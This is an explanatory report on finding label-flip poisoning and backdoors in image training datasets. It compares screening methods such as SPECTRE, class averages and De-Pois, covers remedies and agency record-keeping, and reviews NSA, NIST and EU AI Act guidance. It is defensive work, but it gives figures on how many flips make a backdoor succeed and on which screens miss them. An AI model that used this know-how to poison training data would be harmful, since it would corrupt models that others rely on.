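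If the reference images come from older cameras, the cut-off can be wrong for new images even when every reference label is correct. For example, suppose a single Gaussian feature has variance 1 and the Mahalanobis cut-off flags 5% of the reference images. If a newer camera shifts the feature by one standard deviation, the same cut-off flags 17% of correctly labelled new images. A Wasserstein comparison would also show a difference in every class, whether or not any labels were flipped.

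Missing sub-groups have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If 1% of deer pictures show deer in snow, a random sample of 100 deer pictures has a 37% chance of containing none, and the screen may then flag every picture of deer in snow. Drawing the sample at random from the archive under audit, and having people outside the original process relabel it, avoids the camera problem and makes missing sub-groups less likely.

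### De-Pois and the cost of a small sample

Defences rely on trusted sets of very different sizes. Han and colleagues list methods that assume 100 images, 1,000 images, or 20% of the training data. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, used 1% of CIFAR-10 to detect and repair backdoors in models after training.

*De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the defence that assumes 20%. The defence first enlarges the trusted set with synthetic examples. One network learns to generate examples of each class, and a classifier checks whether they match their labels. The defence then trains two more networks on the enlarged set, which is as big as the original training data. One makes imitations, and the other, called the critic, learns to score examples from the enlarged set higher than imitations. The largest gap in average score that a suitably constrained critic can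 produce equals the Wasserstein distance between the enlarged set and the imitations.

De-Pois flags a suspect example if the critic's score for it is below μ − 1.96σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the enlarged trusted set. If the scores are normally distributed, 2.5% of clean examples fall below this cut-off. That is half the 5% that Chen and colleagues give, because the test flags only low scores. The real rate also depends on how closely the synthetic examples resemble clean data.

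Chen and colleagues tested label flips only on Fourclass, a set of 862 points with two features. There was one poisoned point for every five clean ones, so a screen that flagged nothing would have been 83% accurate. De-Pois reached 88.9% accuracy with 5% of the training data trusted and 92.9% with 20%. The published figures are most consistent with each other if "recall" means the share of clean points that the screen keeps. In that case, De-Pois caught about 68% of the flips with the smaller trusted set and 80% with the larger one.

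They tested other kinds of poison on CIFAR-10. Accuracy against altered images with correct labels was 75.6% with 5% trusted data and 86.9% with 20% (10,000 images). A neighbour check that needs no trusted set was more than 90% accurate.

When Chen and colleagues reduced the trusted share from 5% to 0.5%, accuracy fell from about 90% to 70%, averaged over three datasets. Poisoned examples in the trusted set lowered accuracy by about 10%, and performance dropped quickly once they made up more than a fifth of the set. Performance also declined when the trusted images covered only some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, because the generator couldn't produce examples of the missing classes.

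## From a suspicion score to a decision about the data

A screen ranks images by suspicion, but an auditor still has to decide how far down the list to act and what to do with the images above that cutoff. For example, an archive of 100,000 images might contain 500 labels flipped by an attacker and 3,000 natural labeling errors. A screen might catch 90% of both kinds of wrong label and flag only 2% of the correct ones, which is better than most of the screens described so far did on similar-looking classes.

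| | In the archive | On the list | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacker's flips | 500 | 450 | 9% |
| natural errors | 3,000 | 2,700 | 53% |
| correct labels | 96,500 | 1,930 | 38% |
| total | 100,000 | 5,080 | 100% |

The list is very good for choosing which labels to check, because about 62% of its labels are wrong, compared with 3.5% in a random sample. An auditor who acts on the list without checking it would treat 1,930 correctly labelled images as mislabelled. Because 91% of the listed images were not poisoned, being on the list is no basis for accusing whoever supplied a label.

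The length of the list also doesn't show that an attack took place. An archive with 3,500 natural errors and no attacker would produce the same 5,080 flags. With 3,000 natural errors and no attacker, it would produce 4,640, so an auditor would have to know the natural error rate to well within half a percentage point to notice the excess. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Data Poisoning Detection* lists the same difficulty among the technique's limitations: it is hard to tell poisoned examples from legitimate but unusual ones.

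The other 94,920 images are also not all clean. They include 350 wrong labels, 50 of them the attacker's. Whether 50 is enough to matter depends on the attack. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats it as unsurprising that a backdoor fails once only tens of poisoned images remain. But in CIFAR-10 tests by Hayase and colleagues, 62 images carrying a faint wave pattern gave an attack success of 74%, and 31 gave 32%. Those images contained the trigger, whereas FLIP, which changes only labels, needed about 300 flips to reach 55%.

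### Where to cut the list

An auditor can flag every image above a fixed score, a fixed number of images, or a fixed share of each class.

A fixed cut-off gives a shorter list when the archive is cleaner, but it requires a score whose values can be interpreted. Neighbour disagreement above 0.5 is a sensible starting point because it means that most of an image's neighbours carry another label. The comparison with class averages has no such natural cut-off, so an auditor without trusted images for calibration has to take one from elsewhere. Even an interpretable score can shift when its settings change. When Dey and Islam varied the number of neighbours, AUPRC was highest with 200, while 500 gave a slightly safer and more accurate model. However, more images exceeded the same cut-off with 500, so part of the benefit may have come from deleting more images.

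Flagging a fixed number of the most suspicious images suits a team with a fixed number of hours for checking, and it lets researchers compare screens on equal terms. But that number does not depend on how many labels are bad. An auditor who always deletes the 2,500 most suspicious images will delete 2,500 correctly labelled images from a clean archive.

Ranking all the images together also requires scores that are comparable between classes, and SPECTRE's are not, because it fits each class separately. In the dog-to-cat attack, deleting the highest-scoring images across all classes gave a recall of 0.233, while deleting the same number from the cat class gave 0.805. The first method had low recall because it deleted only 356 images labelled "cat". About 350 of those were flips, so poor ranking within the class was not the cause.

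Cutting a fixed share of each class avoids the comparison but removes many correctly labelled images. Taking 20% of every CIFAR-10 class deletes 10,000 images, of which at most 1,500 have flipped labels and at least 8,500 are correctly labelled. The share can also be too small for a class with many flipped labels. As with trimming, a 20% cut would leave about 200 mislabelled dogs in the cat class even if the ranking were perfect.

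Dey and Islam applied this rule to SPECTRE and describe it as the intended deployment, but Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to delete images from only one class. It looks for the most anomalous class, then deletes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images from it. In their tests, it picked the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. For 1,500 flipped labels, their design would delete 2,250 images instead of 10,000.

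The narrower rule requires the auditor to guess the number of flips, and cleaning one class misses flips elsewhere. In the truck-to-deer attack, 291 of the 1,500 flipped images carried a label other than "deer". Any method that deletes images only after detecting an attack will also delete nothing if it misses the attack. When Dey and Islam gave SPECTRE the affected class in the dog-to-cat attack, it caught 82.8% of the flips, along with 1,739 correctly labelled images. Class averages on a frozen encoder had a similar result without being given the class, catching 90% of the flips along with 2,082 correctly labelled images.

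### Deleting and retraining

The table shows the results after Dey and Islam deleted the most suspicious images and trained a new model on the rest. The class-average score uses trimmed averages computed on a frozen encoder. It has no cut-off of its own, so they deleted as many images as neighbour disagreement flagged at a cut-off of 0.5. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Attack | Screen | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attack success |
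|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck to deer | none | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| truck to deer | class averages | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| dog to cat | none | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| dog to cat | class averages | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

Both screens removed the truck-to-deer backdoor. Deleting 2,981 images restored nearly all the accuracy lost to the attack, judged against the 92.57% reached by a model trained on entirely correct labels. SPECTRE restored about half of the lost accuracy, presumably because it also deleted more than 8,500 correctly labelled images. Jha and colleagues had found SPECTRE similarly effective against their own attack. In their test, the attack success rate was 1.7% after SPECTRE, compared with 86.3% after a clustering defence and 79.4% after a defence based on the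 direction of greatest variation.

Neither screen was good enough for the dog-to-cat attack. After screening with class averages, the model still classified 24.3% of triggered dogs as cats. A clean model already does this for 6.1% of them, so about 18 points of the attack remained. SPECTRE's deletions did not improve accuracy.

Screens can also be compared by how many correctly labelled images they delete to catch 90% of the flips. On truck to deer, class averages deleted 69, SPECTRE 8,555, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. On dog to cat, SPECTRE and spectral signatures fell short of 90% even after deleting half of every class, and activation clustering reached it only by deleting 23,617 correctly labelled images. These gaps are too large to dismiss, but they overstate the difference between the scores themselves, because the older methods had to delete the same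 share of every class, while class averages worked from a single list. An auditor also can't stop at exactly 90%, because finding that point requires knowing which labels are flips.

Deleting many clean images can still be worthwhile when the alternative is a working backdoor. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) describes a screen for attacks that put triggers in the images. It could catch every poisoned image while flagging 20% of the clean ones, and retraining on the remaining images brought attack success below 0.52% for most of the attacks tested. In the example archive, a 20% false-positive rate would mean losing 19,300 correctly labelled images to remove 500 flipped ones. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and can lose a fifth of them with fairly little harm, but a class with 400 images might not be able to.

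These results also come from only one dataset, one network design, one working trigger and one number of flips. Dey and Islam have not released the dog-to-cat labels behind several of their most striking figures, which makes that attack harder for others to check.

### When the better ranking gives the worse model

Dey and Islam then compared five screens on the same frozen features. With each screen, they deleted 2,981 images for truck to deer and 2,728 for dog to cat. The class-average figures differ from those in the previous table by less than the usual variation between training runs.

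| Screen | Truck to deer: AUPRC | Truck to deer: attack success | Dog to cat: AUROC | Dog to cat: AUPRC | Dog to cat: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neighbour disagreement | 0.614 | 8.6% | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| neighbour margin | 0.630 | 11.4% | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| class averages | 0.968 | 0.4% | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| trimmed class averages | 0.976 | 0.2% | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
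| Confident Learning | 0.584 | 51.3% | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

In the dog-to-cat attack, an auditor choosing by AUROC would have picked Confident Learning (0.959) over trimmed class averages (0.951), and the attack would have succeeded 67.3% of the time instead of 25.7%. The two screens with the lowest AUROC produced the two models with the lowest attack success rates.

This happens because AUROC counts mistakes anywhere in the ranking, while the deletions only reach the top 5% or so. Suppose one screen ranks a flip 3,000th and another ranks it 30,000th. The flip contributes much more to the first screen's AUROC, but with a cut at 2,728 it stays in the training data either way. The same effect lowers the AUROC of class averages, because a flip that scores exactly zero ties with tens of thousands of good labels. Each tie counts as half a mistake, though no sensible cut would go that deep.

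AUPRC does better, separating the class-average screens from the other three in both attacks. But it doesn't fully explain how much of an attack remains, because neighbour disagreement and Confident Learning have similar AUPRCs on truck to deer yet leave 8.6% and 51.3% of the attack, respectively. AUPRC summarises the whole ranking, while the new model depends on which flips remain after one cut. Confident Learning may have missed more flips at that cut, or more of the flips that contribute most to the attack, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

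Dey and Islam also treat smaller reversals as meaningful, such as neighbour margin having a better AUPRC than neighbour disagreement but giving worse models. Those gaps are about three points. In the earlier runs, dog-to-cat attack success after filtering varied by about 2.5 points between training runs, so the reversal within the class-average pair in particular could easily be due to chance. The comparison with Confident Learning is much stronger evidence.

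They advise judging a screen by the retrained model, which is sound for researchers, who know the trigger. An auditor doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one, and so can't measure attack success on a real archive. The nearest substitute would be to plant a known attack in a copy of the data and see which screen removes it, in the hope that a real attacker's flips behave similarly.

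### Why catching more flips stopped helping

Dey and Islam simulated an attacker who chose dog-to-cat label flips that would evade a screen based on class averages. Screening by neighbour disagreement caught 45.0% of those flips, compared with 28.4% for class averages, but switching to it made no measurable difference to the attack's success on the retrained model. Dey and Islam conclude that removing more flipped labels eventually stops reducing the attack's success.

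A plausible reason is that attack success isn't proportional to the number of flips. Jha and colleagues' truck-to-deer attack worked almost as well with 1,000 flips as with 1,500, and its success fell steeply only below about 500. On that pattern, a defender who removes a third of 1,500 flips gains almost nothing, and most of the protection comes from removing the last few hundred. Catching either 28% or 45% of the flips would leave enough for the attack to work almost as well. The pattern may not carry over exactly, because the evading attack was much weaker to begin with and the flips that a screen misses aren't the ones FLIP would rank highest. Another possible reason is that the extra flips caught by neighbour disagreement had been contributing little.

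Either way, the experiment compared two recall rates, both below 50%, so it isn't a reason to stop at 80% recall. Against the ordinary dog-to-cat attack, neighbour disagreement caught 67.7% of the flipped labels, and the attack still succeeded 53.6% of the time. Untrimmed class averages caught between 74% and 92% with the same number of deletions, and the attack succeeded 23.0% of the time.

### Delete, relabel, down-weight or look

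Dey and Islam tested only one remedy, deletion. The table below compares the options for the example archive. Its last row uses the error rates that Zeng and colleagues measured for human inspectors.

| What the auditor does with the 5,080 images | Wrong labels still in the data | Correctly labelled images lost |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3,500 | 0 |
| deletes them all | 350 | 1,930 |
| gives each one its best-fitting other label | at least 2,280 | 0 |
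| has a person check them and deletes the rejects | about 610 | about 180 |

Deletion leaves the fewest wrong labels and doesn't require anyone to know the right ones. But it also removes some correctly labelled images, especially unusual ones, which screens flag more often than typical ones. Suppose 1,000 of the correctly labelled images show something rare, such as deer in snow, and the screen flags 70% of them. If it flags only 1.3% of the other correct images, the overall false-positive rate is still 2%. The auditor would see a respectable rate, but the new model would be trained without most of the examples of deer in snow. The Alan Turing Institute identifies this loss of legitimate but unusual examples, and of diversity, as a drawback of high false-positive rates.

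Relabelling keeps every image in use. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) reports a test on a handwritten-digit classifier after a third of its training data had been poisoned. Further training on only the relabelled examples removed the backdoor and kept the model's accuracy on ordinary digits. Those examples contained the trigger, so with correct labels they could teach the model to ignore it. FLIP puts no images with the trigger in the training data, so correcting its flipped labels would probably only remove the examples that teach the backdoor, as deletion does.

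Automatic relabelling also creates a wrong label for every false alarm. It reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the listed labels are wrong and the replacements are mostly right. The example list meets the first condition, since 62% of its labels are wrong. In the class-average list for dog to cat, at most 1,350 of the 2,728 images were flips, so relabelling them all would have introduced at least as many errors as it removed. Some of the new errors could even help the attacker, because a correctly labelled dog that looks like a cat might be relabelled "cat".

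Down-weighting is a compromise that keeps a suspicious image in the training set but makes it count for less. With a weight of one tenth, the 450 flagged flips would influence the model about as much as 45 ordinary images, and the 1,930 flagged images with correct labels would count as much as 193. The weight can also fall gradually as suspicion rises, so that images with nearly the same score are treated similarly instead of being separated by a cut-off. The 50 flips that the screen missed would keep nearly their full weight, as they would if the flagged images were deleted. Dey and Islam name relabelling, down-weighting and training methods that tolerate wrong labels as obvious next steps, but have not yet reported how any of these perform against FLIP.

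At ten seconds an image, a person can check 5,080 images in about 14 hours, while the whole archive would take about 278. Checking the 5,080 recovers roughly 1,750 of the 1,930 correctly labelled images that deletion would have thrown away, and it produces a confirmed list of wrong labels. It is less safe than deletion, because the checkers would let through about 260 wrong labels, including about 37 of the attacker's.

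*Verify your Labels! Trustworthy Predictions and Datasets via Confidence Scores* (Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko, 2024) makes expert review part of the screen. An expert picks a few correctly labelled images per class, and a network learns from them to judge whether two images belong to the same class. The network compares each image in the archive with the chosen images of its assigned class and sends poor matches to the expert. If a rejected image turns out to be correctly labelled but unusual, the expert adds it to the chosen set, retrains the network and scores the whole archive again. Keeping a picture of a deer in snow this way, instead of deleting it, would make the screen less likely to reject other pictures of deer in snow.

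The first round places a considerable burden on the expert. With ten chosen images per class on MNIST, the strictest of three cut-offs caught 99.5% of randomly mislabelled digits but also rejected 32% of correctly labelled ones. The most lenient caught 95.3% and rejected 14%. On MNIST's 60,000 training images, 14% is more than 8,000 false alarms. Doubling the chosen images to 20 per class lowered the most lenient cut-off's false-alarm rate to about 7%.

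Krauß and colleagues say that an expert needs to inspect only about 0.0058% of the data to clean 83.73% of it. For 60,000 images, that would be three or four images, fewer than one per digit. The figure is more likely a proportion of 0.0058 (0.58%), or about 350 images, which matches their largest reference set of 35 images per class. Even then, someone would still have to check or discard about 16% of the dataset.

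## Auditing image data collected by public agencies

MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that the CleanSight students screened, began as a government project. The US Census Bureau wanted software that could read handwritten census forms, and it asked NIST for a dataset for comparing different approaches. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), NIST collected handwriting from thousands of the bureau's field staff across the country and, as a harder test, from 500 high-school students in Maryland. In an early comparison of 46 classifiers from 26 organizations, the high-school students' writing was significantly more difficult to classify.

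NIST's first release used Census Bureau employees' writing for training and students' writing for testing. MNIST's creators mixed writing from both groups in each set so that the two sets would resemble each other. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) rebuilt the dataset from NIST's originals and traced the digits to their writers. They found that 250 students had written 29,050 of the 60,000 training digits, about 48%, and that employees had written the rest.

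### A screen fitted to one group of writers

A screen fitted to one of these groups could flag the other group's writing even if every label were right. As a made-up example, suppose the slant of the digit 7 has mean 0 and variance 1 among employees, and mean 1.5 and variance 2.25 among students. If an auditor fits a Mahalanobis screen to the employees' sevens and sets the cut-off to flag 5% of them, the screen will flag 39% of the students' sevens.

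Fitting the screen to both groups together reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. With equal numbers from each group, the combined class has an average of 0.75 and a variance of 2.19. The standard 5% cut-off, 3.84, now flags 8.3% of the students' sevens and 1.6% of the employees'. Wrong labels also pass more easily. For example, an employee's digit at 3 scores 9 against the employees' own distribution but only 2.3 against the combined one.

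Fitting each group separately avoids both problems, but the auditor has to know which group wrote each digit. Someone could measure the effect on real digits using the writer identities that Yadav and Bottou recovered. An agency has the same problem when its images come from two cameras, two contractors or two regions.

The order of the files can also mislead an auditor. Students wrote the digits in the first 5,001 images of the MNIST test set, and only 48 employees wrote those in the other 4,999. If an auditor used the last 4,999 images as a reference sample, it would contain no student writing.

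That sample would also be less informative than its size suggests, because digits by the same person resemble each other. If each writer contributes m images, and a feature has correlation ρ between two images by the same writer, then the feature's average over n images is only as precise as an average over n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Here m is about 104, so even a correlation of 0.1 would make the 4,999 digits only as informative as about 440 independent ones. A thousand photographs from one inspector or one survey flight are less informative than their number suggests for the same reason.

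### Natural error rates and poisoning rates

An agency also needs to know how many wrong labels its archive would contain without an attacker. The table compares the natural error rates from the benchmark studies with the number of label flips FLIP needed for its truck-to-deer backdoor, with every row scaled to 50,000 images.

| Source of wrong labels | Share of labels | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
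| confirmed errors, at the rate in CIFAR-10's test set | 0.54% | 270 |
| average error in ten benchmark test sets | at least 3.3% | 1,650 |
| majority vote of three paid workers | 9% | 4,500 |
| a single paid worker | 18% | 9,000 |
| FLIP, 55% attack success | 0.6% | 300 |
| FLIP, 87% attack success | 1% | 500 |
| FLIP, 99% attack success | 2% | 1,000 |

Flipping 1,000 labels would raise the number of wrong labels almost fivefold in an archive as accurate as CIFAR-10's test set. The increase would be only about a fifth in an archive labelled by majority vote, and an agency could easily mistake that for a month of poorer labelling. These figures come from benchmarks, so an agency would have to measure its own error rate, which depends on how hard its images are to label and who labels them.

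Many tests of these screens used a higher share of wrong labels than a careful agency is likely to have. Experiments that flipped labels at random mostly changed 5% to 40% of them, so an agency with 1% of its labels wrong should expect lower precision.

Errors in official records are also unlikely to be random. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,100 columns with missing values from 398 public census tables. For each column, they used the other columns to predict which values were missing. Their predictions had an F1 above 0.9 in 91% of the columns, so they concluded that the gaps were mostly systematic. However, a high F1 is easy to get when most values are missing. If 90% of a column is empty, predicting "missing" every time gives an F1 of 0.95.

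Those tables contain numbers and categories, not pictures, but image labels could easily have the same kind of structure. One office may use an old definition of a class, or one contractor may receive all the blurred photographs. The wrong labels would then cluster in one part of the archive, as they do in a targeted attack. Zhu and colleagues also found that corrupting about 5% of the data in a structured way could damage a model far more than random errors did, so even unintended errors can be serious.

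### The records an audit needs

An auditor can run a screen with only images and labels, but needs other records to interpret the flags.

| What the agency needs | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| who labelled each image, and when | compare labellers, and look for a sudden change |
| where each image came from, and with what equipment | fit the screen separately to each site or camera |
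| the original label and every later change | find edits that the screen can't detect |
| repeated labels for some images | estimate the natural error rate |
| enough images in each class and site | estimate averages and spreads for each one |
| people outside the original process who can re-check images | confirm or reject flags |
| a written rule for acting on flags | treat similar cases alike |
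| protection for personal data | use the records lawfully and safely |

The equipment record should include the software that processes the images. MNIST's creators centred each digit, but a rounding error left the average digit half a pixel off centre. Yadav and Bottou found that training on correctly centred images made a model substantially worse on the standard test set. An agency that corrected such a bug halfway through a collection could create two groups of images that differ for no visible reason.

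Reconstructing these details later is slow. Yadav and Bottou started from a published description and old source code that one of them knew well. The description gave the wrong number of digits in one part of NIST's collection and left out much of the image processing. They went through several versions, matching rebuilt digits to their counterparts by finding the pairing with the smallest total distance. The same calculation gives the exact Wasserstein distance between two sets of equal size. Even then, 147 of the 60,000 training images were still shifted by a pixel.

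Fitting a screen to each site also leaves few images for each fit. An archive of 50,000 images with ten classes and 25 sites averages 200 images per class at each site. That is enough to estimate a covariance matrix for a few features, but not for the 384 that a small DINOv2 encoder produces.

### Who supplied the flagged labels

A list of flags is more useful when the auditor knows who supplied each label. The example archive in the previous section had 100,000 images, 500 labels flipped by an attacker, 3,000 natural errors and 5,080 flags. Suppose 100 people each labelled 1,000 of the images, and one of them flipped all 500 labels. An ordinary labeller would have about 46 flags, give or take 7, and the attacker would have about 473. The auditor could easily spot the attacker's account, even though the total number of flags didn't show whether an attack had happened.

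If the attacker instead spread the flips evenly over all 100 accounts, each would have about 51 flags, and the difference would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. A high count doesn't prove intent, because the labeller may have had the hardest images or misunderstood an instruction. The next step would be to give the same images to someone else.

Repeated labels also help estimate the natural error rate. If two people label the same images independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, they disagree on 18% to 19% of them, depending on how often they make the same mistake. The error rate is therefore roughly half the disagreement rate. The estimate is too low if the two people share a misunderstanding, because they then agree on the wrong label.

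Repeated labels make an attack harder as well, provided the agency assigns images at random. Suppose an attacker controls a share a of the labelling accounts. With one label per image, the attacker decides a share a of the labels. With three labels and a majority vote, the attacker needs at least two of the three accounts, which happens with probability

3a² − 2a³

For a = 10%, this is 2.8%. In an archive of 50,000 images, 5,000 of them trucks, the attacker would decide the labels of about 500 trucks under the first arrangement and 140 under the second. FLIP's attack success rate was 87% with 500 freely chosen flips and 12% with 150. An attacker who could flip only the labels they happened to control would probably do worse in both cases. The second arrangement requires three times as much labelling, so the agency might reserve the extra labels for classes where a mistake would do the most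 harm.

### What logs reveal and what distances reveal

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the code, so an agency can detect tampering by computing the code again. A digital signature also ties the file to the person or organization that signed it.

Hashing only the images cannot detect label flips, because changing a label leaves the image file unchanged. The agency has to hash and sign the labels too, preferably as a list that pairs each image's hash with its label, labeller and time of labelling.

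Suppose an agency signs a list of the labels when a contractor delivers 100,000 of them. Over the next year, its staff correct 2,000 labels and an intruder changes another 500. Comparing the signed list with the current labels gives 2,500 differences. If the intruder bypassed the change log, the 500 differences missing from the log are the intruder's changes. If the intruder used a staff member's account, all 2,500 appear in the log as ordinary corrections, but a person can re-check them in about seven hours at ten seconds each.

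Comparing the labels with the signed list works just as well for a dog relabelled "cat" that looks like a cat, which a distance screen would miss. The comparison fails if the contractor's own worker entered the wrong labels before delivery, because the signed list then contains the same wrong labels under a valid signature. To find those, an auditor would need a distance screen, a second label or a person to look at the image.

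The table extends the comparison to other cases. Its entries follow from how each kind of evidence works, not from an experiment.

| What happened | Signed versions and change log | Distributional screen |
|---|---|---|
| someone changed labels after delivery | every changed label | only labels that fit their images poorly |
| a labeller entered wrong labels from the start | who entered them, but not that they are wrong | labels that fit their images poorly |
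| an attacker used a colleague's account | the change, under the wrong name | labels that fit their images poorly |
| a whole team misread its instructions | which team did the work | perhaps a surplus of one kind of image, given a good reference sample |
| a site changed its cameras | the date, if the log covers equipment | many flags on correct labels |
| staff photographed a staged scene | a normal upload | probably nothing |

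### Records that officials know are wrong

The staged scene comes from *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"* (Liu and boyd, 2026), a study of government offices that compares two periods of fieldwork. Liu spent ten months with neighbourhood committees in a northern Chinese city, which the study calls Meritown, and boyd spent four years studying the 2020 US census, partly from inside the Census Bureau.

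Meritown's committees had to document volunteer events that involved more than 15 people and lasted more than 90 minutes. The evidence included a group photograph and two pictures of the volunteers at work. Most of the documented events took place, but few met both requirements. Staff filled out the group photographs with passers-by, colleagues and sometimes Liu. They reused pictures from other events, and when a large group visited, they staged several photographs to save for later. During the pandemic they added face masks with editing software. In November 2021, staff at one committee found an app that removes objects from pictures. Instead of organizing volunteers to clear rubbish, they used the app to erase it from a photograph.

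Suppose an agency trained a classifier on such pictures to recognise clean streets. The edited photograph looks like a clean street and is labelled "clean", so a distance screen is unlikely to flag it. The upload log would also look normal, because an authorised employee uploaded the photograph on the expected day. If most of the pictures were staged, the genuine ones might look like outliers. Reused photographs are easier to find, because an auditor can search for near-duplicates.

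Supervisors didn't fix the problem, because some of them took part in it. Officials validated the edited picture even though anyone who looked closely could see its distorted textures and unnatural edges. When one township official caught a committee misreporting an event, she told its staff to "fake something that is more convincing". She also said she had persuaded inspectors to visit two committees a month instead of five. An agency that asks the same chain of supervisors to confirm its labels may therefore get the same answers again, even if many people sign them.

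New record-keeping rules can have a similar effect when applied retroactively. In June 2021, provincial inspectors asked Meritown for sign-in sheets that the city had never required. Staff spent weeks forging signatures for five years of events, many of which had actually taken place. An agency that demands labelling records for an old archive could lead staff to forge them too, so it would do better to mark the old records as missing and start keeping records now.

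The census part of the study describes alterations made for a different purpose. When a form listed a 3-year-old as the parent of a 37-year-old, staff assumed a mistake and reversed the relationship. They filled in missing households from other sources, because leaving a household out is the same as counting it as zero. They also smoothed reported ages, since too many people give an age ending in 0 or 5. Smoothing makes the overall distribution more accurate, although it introduces errors into some individual records.

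This is reasonable for a census table, but a classifier learns from individual examples. If an agency changed some image labels to correct its totals, the training data could get worse even as the totals improved. The change log should therefore record each edit and the reason for it. Liu and boyd similarly want agencies to keep edit histories, mark records with their origin, and distinguish direct observations from values that a procedure filled in.

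In April 2025, the US Department of Government Efficiency announced that people with impossible birth dates, some of them in the future, had claimed unemployment benefits. Civil servants explained that the entries were deliberately implausible placeholders that helped fight fraud, and that nobody was collecting benefits under them. A statistical screen would have ranked these records among the most suspicious in the database, and only people who knew their history could tell that they were harmless.

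The study shows that a record can be false even when it has a valid signature and a supervisor's approval. It covers two institutions and doesn't deal with training image classifiers, so it can't show how common such records are in image archives.

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency published with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organizations sign the original data, that anyone who later changes the data sign the revision, and that an append-only ledger record every change. A training program should check the database's certificate each time it loads the data. If the check fails, the organization should stop training and audit the whole database.

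The guidance also applies this to routine processing. If staff permanently crop or resize an image, they should store the result as a new entry and document the change. Such a record would have made most of Yadav and Bottou's work unnecessary.

It also warns that attackers who know when a snapshot is due can edit a public source such as Wikipedia shortly beforehand, leaving reviewers no time to undo the change. An agency that exports its labels for training on a fixed date has a similar weakness. It can easily adopt the same remedies, either varying the export date or freezing the labels long enough for someone to review recent edits.

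The guidance is much less specific about statistical checks. It recommends anomaly detection to find and remove suspicious data before training, and "meaningful statistical methods" for comparing training data with test data. It doesn't name a test, so Mahalanobis and Wasserstein screens would both fit. It also doesn't give a cut-off or an acceptable false-positive rate.

Some of this advice would work poorly against label flips. The guidance treats statistical outliers as the likely poison, but a large cluster of flipped labels can look normal because of masking. Removing anomalies without checking them could also conflict with the guidance's recommendation that training data be representative, because rare but correct images often score as anomalies.

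Its rule for telling an attack from ordinary drift is also doubtful here. The rule treats slow changes as more likely to be drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack, but a new camera can change every image overnight, and a patient attacker can flip a few labels a week. A label-only backdoor doesn't change the images at all, so an agency that monitored only its images would miss the attack whether it was slow or abrupt.

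In its announcement *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) encourages federal agencies to review the guide, which is not binding.

NIST's attack taxonomy lists outlier detection and clustering among the defences against poisoning, and describes several published methods without prescribing any. It says that cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it and less well against stealthy attacks. That is broadly true, but masking is an exception, because a large share of poisoned points can distort the statistics used to detect them.

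NIST calls targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against and cites an impossibility result for attacks on a whole sub-group, such as all the pickups among the trucks. To reduce the risk, it suggests cleaning the data, controlling access to it and recording where it came from. It also mentions protecting the data's integrity after cleaning. The order matters because signing a dataset before cleaning it would protect the poisoned data too.

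Hershkovitz (2026) takes a similar position on national-security agencies in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a policy memorandum from an Israeli research institute. Hershkovitz argues that screening tools struggle to detect poison designed to look valid and that no single layer of defence is reliable, and recommends that agencies require provenance and integrity controls while building a dataset, not just before deploying a model. The memorandum does not test these controls. Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported the project behind it.

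### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Article 10 covers data and data governance. Article 15, as Zhu and colleagues summarize it, requires high-risk systems to achieve and maintain appropriate accuracy, robustness and resilience throughout their life. Providers have to turn these general terms into measurable checks, and technical standards are one way to demonstrate compliance. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), difficulties with those standards helped to delay the deadlines.

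The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made that delay law in July 2026. The new dates, as Orrick gives them, are:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| high-risk because they fall under the EU product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| intended for use by public authorities | compliance by 2 August 2030 |

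An Annex III system already on the market before December 2027 is subject to the new duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The 2030 date therefore matters most for an agency's older systems, which might otherwise be exempt. Whether an agency's image classifier is high-risk depends on what the agency uses it for.

The Omnibus also widens the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary, and the organization must first consider whether less sensitive or synthetic data would work. It must also replace names with codes where appropriate, restrict access, limit sharing and delete the data on time. Detecting poisoned labels is a different purpose, so an agency probably couldn't rely on this provision alone, but the safeguards are a sensible model for an audit.

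Most of the statistics can be computed with codes in place of labellers' names. An auditor can compare labellers 17 and 62 without knowing who they are, and a separate office can keep the key in case an investigation needs it. Blurring faces in the images is more likely to distort the screen's results. If the agency blurs only its newer photographs, a Wasserstein comparison may show a difference between years that comes from the blurring.

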